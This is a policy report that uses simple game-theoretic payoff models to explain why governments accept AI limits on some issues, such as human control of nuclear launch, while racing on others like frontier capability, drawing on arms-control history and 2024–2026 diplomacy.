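# How government preferences for AI restraint differ from one issue to another

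## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Governments limit artificial intelligence (AI) in some uses and race to improve it in others, sometimes in the same week and with the same rival. On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its controls on the advanced chips that China can buy or rent abroad. On 19 November Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, by the American account, agreed to keep humans involved in major military action. The United States had opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, and *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with no commitment to such rules.

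Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account of Shenzhen in an interview that AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no tension between that view and the understanding with Xi, which he said had "nothing to do with competition".

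The claim to test is that a government's attitude to AI restraint depends on the issue, so that it ranks the possible outcomes differently from one issue to another. An issue here is one use or property of AI that states could limit on its own. In the strong form of the claim, the same government would choose a limit on everybody over a lead for itself on one issue, and would choose the lead on another. A weaker form requires only that the rankings differ somewhere. For instance, a government might prefer a mutual limit to a race on one issue, and the race to the limit on another.

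At least two other explanations fit the events of that November week. A government might want a lead on every issue and accept limits only where no lead is possible. Or it might rank the outcomes the same way on every issue, but trust its rival (or its own ability to catch the rival cheating) more on some issues than on others.

### Four outcomes and how to rank them

When two rival states can each develop or forgo a technology, each government faces four possible outcomes: both restrain, it alone develops and leads, both develop, or it alone restrains and lags. A preference ranking is a government's order of these outcomes from best to worst. Twenty-four rankings are possible, but three comparisons matter most. The government chooses between mutual restraint and leading if the rival restrains, and between mutual development and lagging if the rival develops. The third comparison, between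 mutual restraint and mutual development, determines whether a limit is worth negotiating.

Theorists of international politics have named the patterns that matter most here. The table gives a typical ranking for each, on the assumption that both states share it.

| Pattern | Ranking, best to worst | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | I lead, both restrain, both develop, I lag | Both gain from a limit, and each gains more by breaking it while the other complies |
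| Assurance game | Both restrain, I lead, both develop, I lag | Each keeps the limit as long as it expects the other to |
| Deadlock | I lead, both develop, both restrain, I lag | There is no agreement to be had |
| Harmony | Both restrain, I lead, I lag, both develop | Each restrains whatever the other does, so a treaty adds little |

In Harmony, a government would rather lag behind a rival than race it. This preference makes sense where the technology mainly endangers its owner. For example, a general staff that thinks an automated launch system might start a war by mistake has no reason to want one merely because the enemy has built one.

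The table distinguishes two preferences that sound alike, preferring mutual restraint to a race and preferring it to a lead. The first is weaker. Almost anyone in an expensive race can agree that everybody would be better off without it, and in a prisoner's dilemma both sides do agree and race anyway. An official who says that nobody wins an arms race has expressed only this preference. A government with the second preference would turn down a lead even if it could take one and its rival could do nothing about it. Almost any government that develops a technology would rather be ahead of its rival than level with it, so a government that prefers mutual restraint to a lead will also prefer it to a race, but one that prefers mutual restraint to a race may still prefer a lead to both.

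A government that prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome may still refuse to restrain itself. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 4, a lead at 3, a race at 2 and lagging at 0, and let *p* be the probability that the rival keeps to the limit. Restraining is then worth 4*p*, and developing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better only if 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, so the government must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will keep to the limit. If lagging were worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold would be one-half. The numbers are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on them. Fear of falling behind can prevent a limit that both sides want, even if neither wants to lead.

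Militaries know this fear well, and *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned that competition could push them to speed up their operations and take humans out of decisions even if they would rather not. The report recalled that Robert Work, when he was US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors fielded "Terminators" that decided faster, even if they decided badly. A government that builds under this pressure looks the same from outside as a government in deadlock that never wanted a limit, but the remedies are quite different. CNAS recommended confidence-building measures such as sharing information, giving notice and monitoring. These can raise *p*, which may be enough in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government that becomes surer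 of its rival's restraint still does better by cheating, unless it expects the rival to find out and respond. In a deadlock, nobody wants the limit that the measures would support.

### Preferences, positions and kinds of limit

Governments publish their positions, but not how they rank the possible outcomes. In *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik defined state preferences as an ordering among the outcomes that international politics might produce. He distinguished them from strategies, tactics and policies, including the passing bargaining positions of everyday diplomacy. Preferences in this sense do not change because a rival has made a move. A government that raises military spending in response to an adversary's build-up has changed its strategy but not its preferences. If a new ruling elite raises spending because it is committed to taking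 territory, the change in strategy comes from a change in preferences.

The distinction makes the chip controls harder to interpret. They may come from a government that wants to lead regardless of what China does, or from one that would accept mutual restraint but expects China to refuse it. It is also unclear whose preference they express. Moravcsik allowed for "disaggregated" states, in which executives, regulators and other bodies run partly separate foreign policies for different interests at home. This may be happening in Washington. AsiaOne reported that Bessent had spoken of differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, then played them down after Shenzhen. "The American preference" is shorthand for the outcome of such disputes, and it can change when a different department wins.

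Limits also differ in whether they cover use or development. A limit on use forbids certain acts with a technology but lets states build and own it, whereas a limit on development forbids building it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war, but a state could comply with it and still keep a large weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned states from developing and stockpiling these weapons.

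A promise to keep humans involved in major military action is a limit on use, so a government can make it while trying to build the best military AI in the world. If the limits proposed for one issue concern use and those proposed for another concern development, a government could accept the first and reject the second because it dislikes development limits in general. Its choices would then reflect the kind of limit rather than the issue. A fair test of the claim has to compare the same kind of limit across issues, or at least note where this isn't possible.

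The same goes for legal form. A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it, and other parties can hold them to it. A political declaration states what its signatories intend to do, and a government can change its mind without breaking a legal obligation. The main example for military AI is the 2023 US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Declarations are easier to join and leave than treaties, so signing one is weaker evidence that a government prefers restraint. It is still some evidence, because publicly breaking its word damages a government's reputation.

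### What the consensus rule hides

The Geneva conference met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text that all the others want. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, whose figures Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, counts 130 countries worldwide in favour of a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons and only about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The opponents would lose a majority vote, but under consensus one objection is enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced the failure to launch negotiations to Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate"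 in the final report. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status they left open.

The rule that one state's objection can block a text makes preferences harder to infer. Once one state has objected, others that dislike the text can stay quiet and avoid the blame. A state that does not want to be bound by a treaty can also support it in public, confident that another state will block it. Votes and speeches in such a forum are therefore weaker evidence of preferences than they seem, and a state's support is the strongest evidence when the state had reason to think the proposal might pass.

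### The four issues

This report tests the claim on four issues: human control of nuclear launch, autonomous weapons, the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, and the general capability of frontier models, which are the most advanced general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These issues are useful for the test because they differ in who is endangered, who stands to gain and what a government would have to give up. The United States and China matter most overall, but Russia must also be included on nuclear and autonomous weapons.

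Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds a nuclear strike. A mistake in this system could destroy the state that operates it. A government would gain mostly speed by taking humans out of the launch decision, and one that promises to keep them there may be giving up an option it never wanted. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, mainly endanger soldiers and civilians where the fighting is. They give an advantage to the army that has them, and a strict limit would take away something that commanders want and manufacturers already sell.

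The people who would gain most from AI's help with biological weapons include terrorists and others whom no government controls. A state has good reason to want its rivals to restrict this help, because a pathogen released through carelessness in one country can spread to the next. The burden of limits falls mainly on AI companies and on researchers who want open access to models and biological data.

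Frontier capability is the hardest issue to describe in these terms because it is a general ability rather than a particular use. The same model can write commercial software, assist a chemist and help an intelligence service find flaws in a foreign network. Limiting it would mean giving up both economic growth and military power in return for protection against dangers whose size experts dispute. It also contributes to the other three issues, so governments may not be able to treat limits on it as a separate issue.

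### Preferences that belong to an issue

The idea that states want different things on different issues is much older than the dispute about AI. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye gave it a well-known form in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), which contrasts two opposite models of world politics. In the realist model, states compete for security and force is the decisive tool. The other model is complex interdependence. Looking back on the book in the *Review of International Political Economy*, Keohane described it as a world in which many actors besides states take part, issues do not necessarily form a hierarchy, and force is of little value. He and Nye thought that neither model described the whole world, and that regions and issue areas lay closer to one or the other.

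Moravcsik's theory of preferences has a similar basis. *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe* (Moravcsik, 2018) divided explanations of what states want into two kinds. One appeals to an overarching national priority, such as security for realists or total welfare for economists. The other appeals to values and interests specific to a single issue area. Moravcsik favoured the second, crediting Keohane and Nye among others. In the early 1960s, for example, France opted for a common European farm policy, although Charles de Gaulle's deep nationalist aversion to supranational institutions would have led one to expect a refusal. It did so because it wanted access to a protected German market for its farmers and could not afford to keep subsidising their surpluses alone.

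A theory that fits agriculture among allies does not automatically fit weapons among rivals. Moravcsik counted defence among the policies with issue-specific goals, but also conceded that overarching concerns can have a secondary effect. All four AI issues bear on security, three of them directly, which puts them nearer the realist end of Keohane and Nye's scale, where one would expect a single national priority to dominate. Moravcsik (2022), in *Liberal Theories of International Relations*, answered that even there states keep compromising their security for other ends, sometimes just to save tax dollars. Realists will want stronger evidence for this when the rival is China or the United States.

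The claim about AI does not need the whole theory. A government that cared only about its own security could still rank outcomes differently across issues if a lead made it safer on one and less safe on another. AI could easily produce such differences. CNAS compared it to the internal combustion engine, a general-purpose technology with many applications, any of which might strengthen or weaken international stability. For example, a defence ministry could consistently want AI to speed up its analysis of satellite images but want it kept out of nuclear launch orders.

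## Why the same government can rank outcomes differently on different issues

Officials occasionally compare the possible outcomes of a rivalry in writing. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off, and if both did, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be wasted. Nicholson concluded that building was better on balance. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who reprinted the memorandum, noted in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

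The small model below includes the outcome that Nicholson left out, and shows what has to differ between two issues for a government to rank the outcomes differently. The model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented, not measured from any real government.

### Five quantities

Two states each decide whether to develop a use of AI or forgo it. Five quantities matter to each of them:

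- *g* is the benefit of having the technology even if the rival has it too.
- *a* is the extra gain from leading.
- *b* is the loss from lagging, which the model assumes to be at least as large as *a*.
- *s* is the harm that a state's own use risks to itself, for instance through an accident.
- *t* is the harm that the rival's use risks to it, apart from any competitive disadvantage.

If mutual restraint is worth 0, the other outcomes follow by addition.

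| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 |
| I lead | *g* + *a* − *s* |
| Both develop | *g* − *s* − *t* |
| I lag | −*b* − *t* |

Most of these terms have a counterpart in Jervis's article on the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis went through the four outcomes to ask what makes cooperation more likely despite this. Cooperation is easier if a state loses little when others exploit it (a low *b*) and gains little by exploiting them (a low *a*). It is also easier if a breakdown would harm everybody (a high *s* and *t*). Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drove the dilemma more strongly than anything else, which is why *b* is assumed to be at least as large as *a*.

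These are estimates, and people in the same government can disagree about them. Jervis recalled the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates expected catastrophe if the Soviets built the bomb first. Both camps wanted the United States to be secure but put very different values on *b*.

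Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to limit weapons from antiquity onwards and concluded that success depends on whether a limit is desirable and feasible. They judge desirability by weighing a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", or a state's wish to keep the weapon against its wish to restrain its enemies. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical ones, but nuclear states have kept them because nothing else gives such a decisive advantage. Most states have given up chemical weapons, although these have some military use, at least because they force enemy troops to fight in gas masks.

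Military value corresponds to *g*, *a* and *b* in the model, and horribleness mostly to *s* and *t*. The fit is imperfect because a government may find a weapon inhumane even if it never endangers its own people. *s* can include that objection as a disadvantage the government sees in using the weapon itself.

According to Scharre and Lamberth, the feasibility of a limit depends on how clear it is, whether states can comply, whether they can verify that others do, and how many states have to agree. These factors mainly affect how confident a government can be that its rival will keep to the limit, rather than how much it would like the limit if everybody kept to it.

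### Four cases

Let *c* = *s* − *g* be a state's net loss from using the technology, leaving its rival aside. It is negative if the technology is worth having for its own sake.

If the rival restrains, leading is worth *a* − *c* and restraint is worth 0, so restraint is better only if *c* is greater than *a*. If the rival develops, developing is worth −*c* − *t* and lagging is worth −*b* − *t*. The *t* cancels out, so restraint is better only if *c* is greater than *b*. Mutual restraint is better than mutual development if *c* + *t* is positive. These comparisons produce the four patterns already introduced.

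| Condition | Pattern |
|---|---|
| *c* is greater than *b* | Harmony: restraint is best whatever the rival does |
| *c* is between *a* and *b* | Assurance game |
| *c* is less than *a*, and *c* + *t* is positive | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *c* + *t* is negative | Deadlock |

A government therefore prefers mutual restraint to a lead only if *c* exceeds *a*. The strong form of the claim about AI requires *c* to exceed *a* on one issue and be below it on another. The weaker form can hold even if the government would take a lead on every issue, as long as *c* + *t* is positive on one issue and negative on another.

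The harm from the rival's use, *t*, affects only how a government ranks mutual restraint against mutual development. Fear of a rival's AI is a reason to want a treaty, but not a reason to hold back alone or to keep a treaty the government could safely break. So officials' alarm about what the other side is building is very weak evidence of whether they would give up the same thing.

The assumption about *b* also matters. If *a* were larger than *b* and *c* lay between them, each state would want to develop if its rival restrained and to restrain if its rival developed. This is Chicken, which Jervis distinguished from the other games because mutual non-cooperation is the worst outcome for both sides. Each then tries to convince the other that it will not back down.

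The closest published model is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to AGI, and acceleration by either does the same harm to both. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone is larger than this harm, and a coordination game that works like the assurance game here if it is smaller.

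Deadlock and Harmony cannot occur in the model of Abraham and colleagues. The model assumes that acceleration brings no extra benefit when both countries do it, so mutual caution is always better than mutual haste. It also assumes that a country whose rival is accelerating already faces the full harm, so it loses nothing by accelerating too. These simplifications are reasonable for studying AGI alone, but a comparison across issues must include the benefit *g* and separate the harm a country risks through its own conduct from the harm it risks through its rival's.

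### Four issues in numbers

The values below yield one example of each pattern, by design.

| Issue | *g* | *a* | *b* | *s* | *t* | Both restrain | I lead | Both develop | I lag | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated nuclear launch | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −8 | −19 | −14 | Harmony |
| Unsafeguarded models usable for bioweapons | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −1 | −6 | −7 | Assurance game |
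| Autonomous weapons | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | −1 | −7 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Frontier capability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 11 | 2 | −11 | Deadlock |

Automated launch could destroy its owner by mistake, so *c* is 9, and it adds only a little speed, so *b* is 4. The government would rather lag, at −14, than match its rival, at −19. Scharre and Lamberth thought that an adversary probably could not observe restrictions on AI in nuclear command. This would worry a government with this ranking, because it still fears the rival's system, but would not give it a reason to build its own.

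A more vulnerable state might fear that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. If it therefore valued automation at 10 instead of 1, *c* would be 0 and the issue would be a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis contrasted Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which could safely wait to see what a potential aggressor did, with Austria, which could not because it had strong powers on its borders.

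For biological weapons, "developing" means letting companies release powerful models without safeguards, which makes products cheaper and research more open. James Fearon argued in the collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that AGI's main threat to national security was the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the means of mass subversion to individuals and small groups, more than a great-power war. A government gains little from being the only one to run this risk, so *a* is low. But it loses something if its companies must follow rules that foreign competitors escape, so *b* is higher.

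This is an assurance game, so the decision again depends on *p*, the probability that the rival keeps to the limit. In the model, restraint is better if *p* exceeds (*b* − *c*)/(*b* − *a*), which is one-half with these numbers.

Autonomous weapons promise a real advantage in battle and do most of their harm elsewhere. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI models, describes them in almost the same way. In its scenario, mutual limits preserve rough military parity, but a state's best outcome is to accelerate while its rival complies. The scenario reflects only its designers' judgement and is not evidence of what defence ministries want.

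The scope of a limit also affects these numbers. Scharre and Lamberth attributed the success of the ban on permanently blinding lasers partly to its narrowness, since armies could still use lasers that temporarily dazzle an enemy. A ban this narrow covers only weapons for which *g* and *a* are small. Two governments could give different answers about "autonomous weapons" because they have different weapons in mind.

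The high *g* for frontier capability represents economic growth and military uses that are valuable even without a lead. In the example, it outweighs the two risks combined, so both governments prefer the race over a halt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security equals its own capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a weight. That formula has no term for the harm a state's own systems might do to it, so pausing alone can only make the state less secure. The paper's justification is that strategic defeat is an immediate risk, while the loss of control over AI is a prospective one.

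Fearon argues in his paper that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because AGI would provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. If he is right, lagging would be less bad for a nuclear power, and *b* therefore lower, than talk of domination implies. However, Karl Mueller argued in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are correct, so a government that wrongly expects to be disarmed will still choose as though *b* were enormous.

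### How a belief about danger changes the game

Suppose the government in the frontier example comes to think that its own models are much more dangerous than it had assumed, and *s* rises from 3 to 15. The payoffs become 0 for mutual restraint, −1 for leading, −10 for mutual development and −11 for lagging, which changes the game from deadlock to an assurance game. Only the government's estimate of the danger has changed. It values growth, leadership and safety from domination as much as before, so *g*, *a* and *b* are unchanged.

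With the other numbers fixed, deadlock ends when *s* passes 5, but the assurance game begins only at 14. Between those values, the government would like a treaty but would cheat on it if it could. The assurance game lasts only until *s* reaches 16, when restraint becomes the government's best choice whatever its rival does. A government that becomes more alarmed may therefore start by sincerely supporting limits that it could not be trusted to keep.

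*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race game with a similar transition. In each round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. If only one player is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. A single round is therefore a deadlock, in which both players do better if both are unsafe than if both are safe. But unsafe play also builds up a private risk over the race. Once this risk can exceed about 13%, two players who always choose safety do better in total than two who never do, even though the unsafe choice still earns more in every round.

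Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a comparable result for two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. When the risk of a common disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing its strategy alone. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Pacing means waiting for safety research to catch up, so a firm postpones the benefits of development instead of renouncing them. A government offered a temporary halt would likewise give up less than the full *g*.

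The range of conditions under which trust decides the outcome depends heavily on the model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every economically relevant field, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Under its formulas for evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, pausing is the best response to a pausing rival once the harm from losing control reaches about 1.6 times the value of winning. Pausing is the best response to a racing rival only once that harm reaches about 8.9 times the value of winning. Between those two levels, the outcome depends on whether each government trusts the other to pause.

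The danger and the prize may also be linked. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it increases the risk of great-power war, of losing control of the system and of undermining liberal democracy. They concluded that this is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In the terms used here, a higher *a* brings a higher *s*. The conclusion holds only if *s* rises enough to exceed *a*, and a government confident in its own engineers could easily believe in the prize but doubt the danger.

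### Who is ahead when the halt begins

So far mutual restraint has been worth 0 to both states, as though neither had begun. But a halt at present levels preserves any existing gap. In an example with the original frontier numbers, a halt might freeze half the advantage of leading and half the disadvantage of lagging, while a race would end with the two states level. The leader then gets 3 from a halt and 2 from a race, so it has a reason to negotiate. The follower has no such reason, because it gets −4 from a halt and 2 from a race. The issue is now a prisoner's dilemma for the leader but still a deadlock for the follower, even though the two governments agree about every benefit and danger.

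With *s* at 15, the follower gets −4 from a halt and −10 from a race, and both governments would want the limit. But unlike the leader, the follower would still prefer a lead, at −1, to a halt that kept it behind.

Whether the trailing country favours a mutual pause depends on what it expects from a race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause that benefits both countries because it reduces danger and development costs while preserving each side's share of strategic control. The trailing country loses nothing from the freeze if it would have stayed behind anyway, but its objection is strongest if it expects to catch up.

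Gan's worked example also shows why a leader might want a mutual halt but refuse a unilateral one. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from methods that spread from the leader. If the leader stops alone, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to borrow as the gap narrows. The leader has more time than the six-month gap suggests, but it still loses its lead within a year.

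A state that is ahead won't necessarily offer to freeze its lead, since it has little reason to want a halt if it thinks it can extend its advantage. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the United States tried to lock in its nuclear advantage during the 1940s and 1950s by enlarging its stockpile. The main arms control agreements came after much of the gap had closed and further competition had made deterrence unstable.

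Roussel and colleagues found that the temptation to race is strongest when rivals are nearly level, which seems to conflict with this history. The two may be compatible if near-equals race while they think they can win and accept limits once they think they cannot. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a clear frontrunner may also pause while the laggard races on, because the frontrunner can expect to win without the extra risk. Because the size of the gap changes what a government wants, its ranking of outcomes on a single issue can shift as the technology advances.

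### What the model leaves out

The model has only two states, and mutual restraint removes every danger from rivals. In reality, a third country may release the AI model or build the weapon that the first two have forgone, which leaves part of *t* in place and makes the bargain less attractive. Scharre and Lamberth found that limits are more feasible when fewer states have to agree. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect a pause to be rational in fewer cases when there are more competitors.

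Treating each state as having a single set of payoffs can be misleading, as the hydrogen bomb debate suggests. Jervis noted that cooperation is especially hard where a military-industrial complex values arms for their own sake. Roussel and colleagues describe "nested games" inside countries, such as a governing party's contest to keep the American presidency, which can favour policies that harm the country in the long run.

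Uncertainty about a technology can make governments either less or more willing to restrain it. Scharre and Lamberth pointed out that states may refuse to give up a new weapon because they do not yet know its military value, and may not understand its horrors until someone uses it, as happened with poison gas. Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, found that moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is achievable makes a pause more attractive, because neither side can be sure racing would win anything.

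The most serious omission is time, because states in a prisoner's dilemma may meet repeatedly and can punish each other for cheating. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) examines how such reciprocity can sustain cooperation when states care enough about the future and can detect cheating. Reciprocity is more promising for weapons that armies use repeatedly than for AGI, which might arrive only once. In the repeated version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, cooperation is easiest to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and caution brings large benefits in the meantime. If AGI seemed imminent, the threat of later punishment would do little to deter cheating.

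Restraint is also harder to interpret when governments deal with each other repeatedly, because a government that prefers a lead to mutual restraint can still keep to a limit for years out of fear of reprisal. Scharre and Lamberth observed that Germany used poison gas extensively during the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate in kind.

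## Human control over nuclear launch and major military operations

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first limit on military AI that the United States and China had stated together. The statement covers only that decision, and AI could still be used in any other step of nuclear command and control.

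### Six steps from warning to launch

Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars track any missiles that follow. Duty officers then judge whether the signals show a real attack, usually by comparing data from different types of sensor. Commanders brief the political leader on the situation and the options, and the leader decides whether to order a strike. If the leader orders one, the order is sent in code over a communications network to submarine, bomber and missile crews, who check that it is genuine before they fire.

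A trained model could detect a missile in noisy satellite data, estimate how likely an attack is, or rank a president's options by their predicted results. It could also route an order around damaged communication links or, in the extreme case, give the order itself.

Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, use "AI" in this context to mean systems trained on large datasets, not systems that follow pre-programmed rules. By that definition, a tripwire that fired missiles when certain sensors went off would be automation but not AI. The 2024 wording also rules out the tripwire, because it requires a human decision regardless of the type of machine.

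Militaries want AI mainly for the early steps. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. In March 2026 the commander called AI "integral" to the command's mission because it helps interpret vast amounts of data. This statement is hard to reconcile with any wish to keep AI out of nuclear operations altogether, though it does not prove that AI already assesses warnings of attack.

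Britain, France and the United States have made a broader promise than the one Biden and Xi made. In a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), they repeated their commitment to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The table compares the two promises.

| Step | Possible use of AI | Biden–Xi wording | American, British and French wording |
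|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Detecting launches in satellite and radar data | Not covered | Covered if critical to informing the decision |
| Warning assessment | Estimating whether an attack is real | Not covered | Covered if critical to informing the decision |
| Advice | Comparing options and predicting the enemy's response | Not covered | Covered if critical to informing the decision |
| Decision | Ordering or withholding a strike | Covered | Covered |
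| Transmission | Routing orders and detecting intruders in the network | Not covered | Covered if critical to execution |
| Execution | Launching and guiding weapons | Not covered | Covered if critical to execution |

The scope of the promise depends largely on the word "critical", which the three governments interpret for themselves. They could let a model filter satellite images and still keep their promise, as long as a person checked the result before it reached the president. The promise does not specify how thorough that check must be.

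### From the Western pledge to the joint statement

The older, broader promise dates from 2022, when the three Western nuclear powers made it together at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States included it in the first text of the Political Declaration in February 2023 but dropped it from the later version. On 2 May 2024, the State Department official Paul Dean invited China and Russia to make a similar pledge, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*.

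Beijing did not accept the invitation for six months. The *South China Morning Post* had reported that Biden and Xi would promise to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads when they met in California in November 2023, but they agreed only to hold government talks on AI. In July 2024 China suspended its arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. Its foreign ministry said the talks could continue only if Washington respected China's core interests. At a summit in Seoul that September, about 60 states supported a document on military AI that called for human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons, but China declined to endorse it.

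China's delay was more likely due to dislike of the negotiation than of the promise itself, and none of this suggests that it wanted a machine to launch its missiles. China has a much smaller arsenal than the United States or Russia and has long resisted talks that might constrain it. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that the states with the largest arsenals should first reduce them substantially, which would create the conditions for others to join. Beijing may have seen a small pledge on AI as the first step into such talks. Washington also wanted the pledge, which gave Beijing a reason to delay it.

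Xi eventually agreed to the narrow wording. Beijing may have insisted on leaving out the "informing and executing" of decisions to keep its options open for AI in its warning system. Or it may have been mainly concerned with status, and preferred a statement made by two leaders to a text that others had drafted.

### The 2025 vote at the United Nations

Mexico proposed a much wider limit in 2025. The UN General Assembly's non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urged the nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines under which AI in these systems could not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell other states how they put this into practice.

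The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations listed the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, although four had already promised to keep humans in control of the decision to launch, and the text noted those promises.

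These votes are better evidence of government preferences than speeches made under the CCW's consensus rule, because the Assembly decides by majority. Mexico had also made the text easy to support. Its delegate told the committee that it created no new process and would cost nothing.

The Western three objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. Russia's objections went further. According to UN Transcripts, its delegate argued that nuclear AI could not be separated from the wider strategic balance and that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in any discussion. He also called the resolution premature, arguing that governments had no shared definition of "artificial intelligence" or "human control" and that any promise could therefore be interpreted in many ways.

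China's reasons are less clear. RSIS describes them only as similar to those of the other nuclear powers. According to RSIS, Pakistan complained that the text left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how nuclear states manage those systems and how much they disclose.

A government that opposes this resolution does not necessarily favour automated launch. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* finds the American vote consistent with President Trump's aim of "global dominance in artificial intelligence". On another resolution about military AI, the American delegation had warned against a global regime that would put a critical technology under central control. If the same concern explains the nuclear vote, Washington was protecting its freedom to develop AI in general, and its preference on one issue influenced its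 vote on another. But Britain and France, neither of them a serious contender for dominance in AI, voted the same way and gave the same reason in the same document. The simpler explanation is that nuclear powers do not want other states to supervise their command systems.

Some governments friendlier to the resolution shared part of the Western complaint. Australia voted for it but wanted more about AI's opportunities, while Japan abstained because it saw a need to balance risks and opportunities. Egypt was less sympathetic to the complaint. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in order to win over the nuclear-weapon states, and that they had "still elected to turn their back".

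The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda for its 2026 session. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed countries to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

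The Shenzhen understanding of 19 November 2026 extends the idea of human control from nuclear weapons to military operations in general, but in much vaguer terms. Bessent described it on CNBC the next day, and AsiaOne quotes three versions from that interview: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

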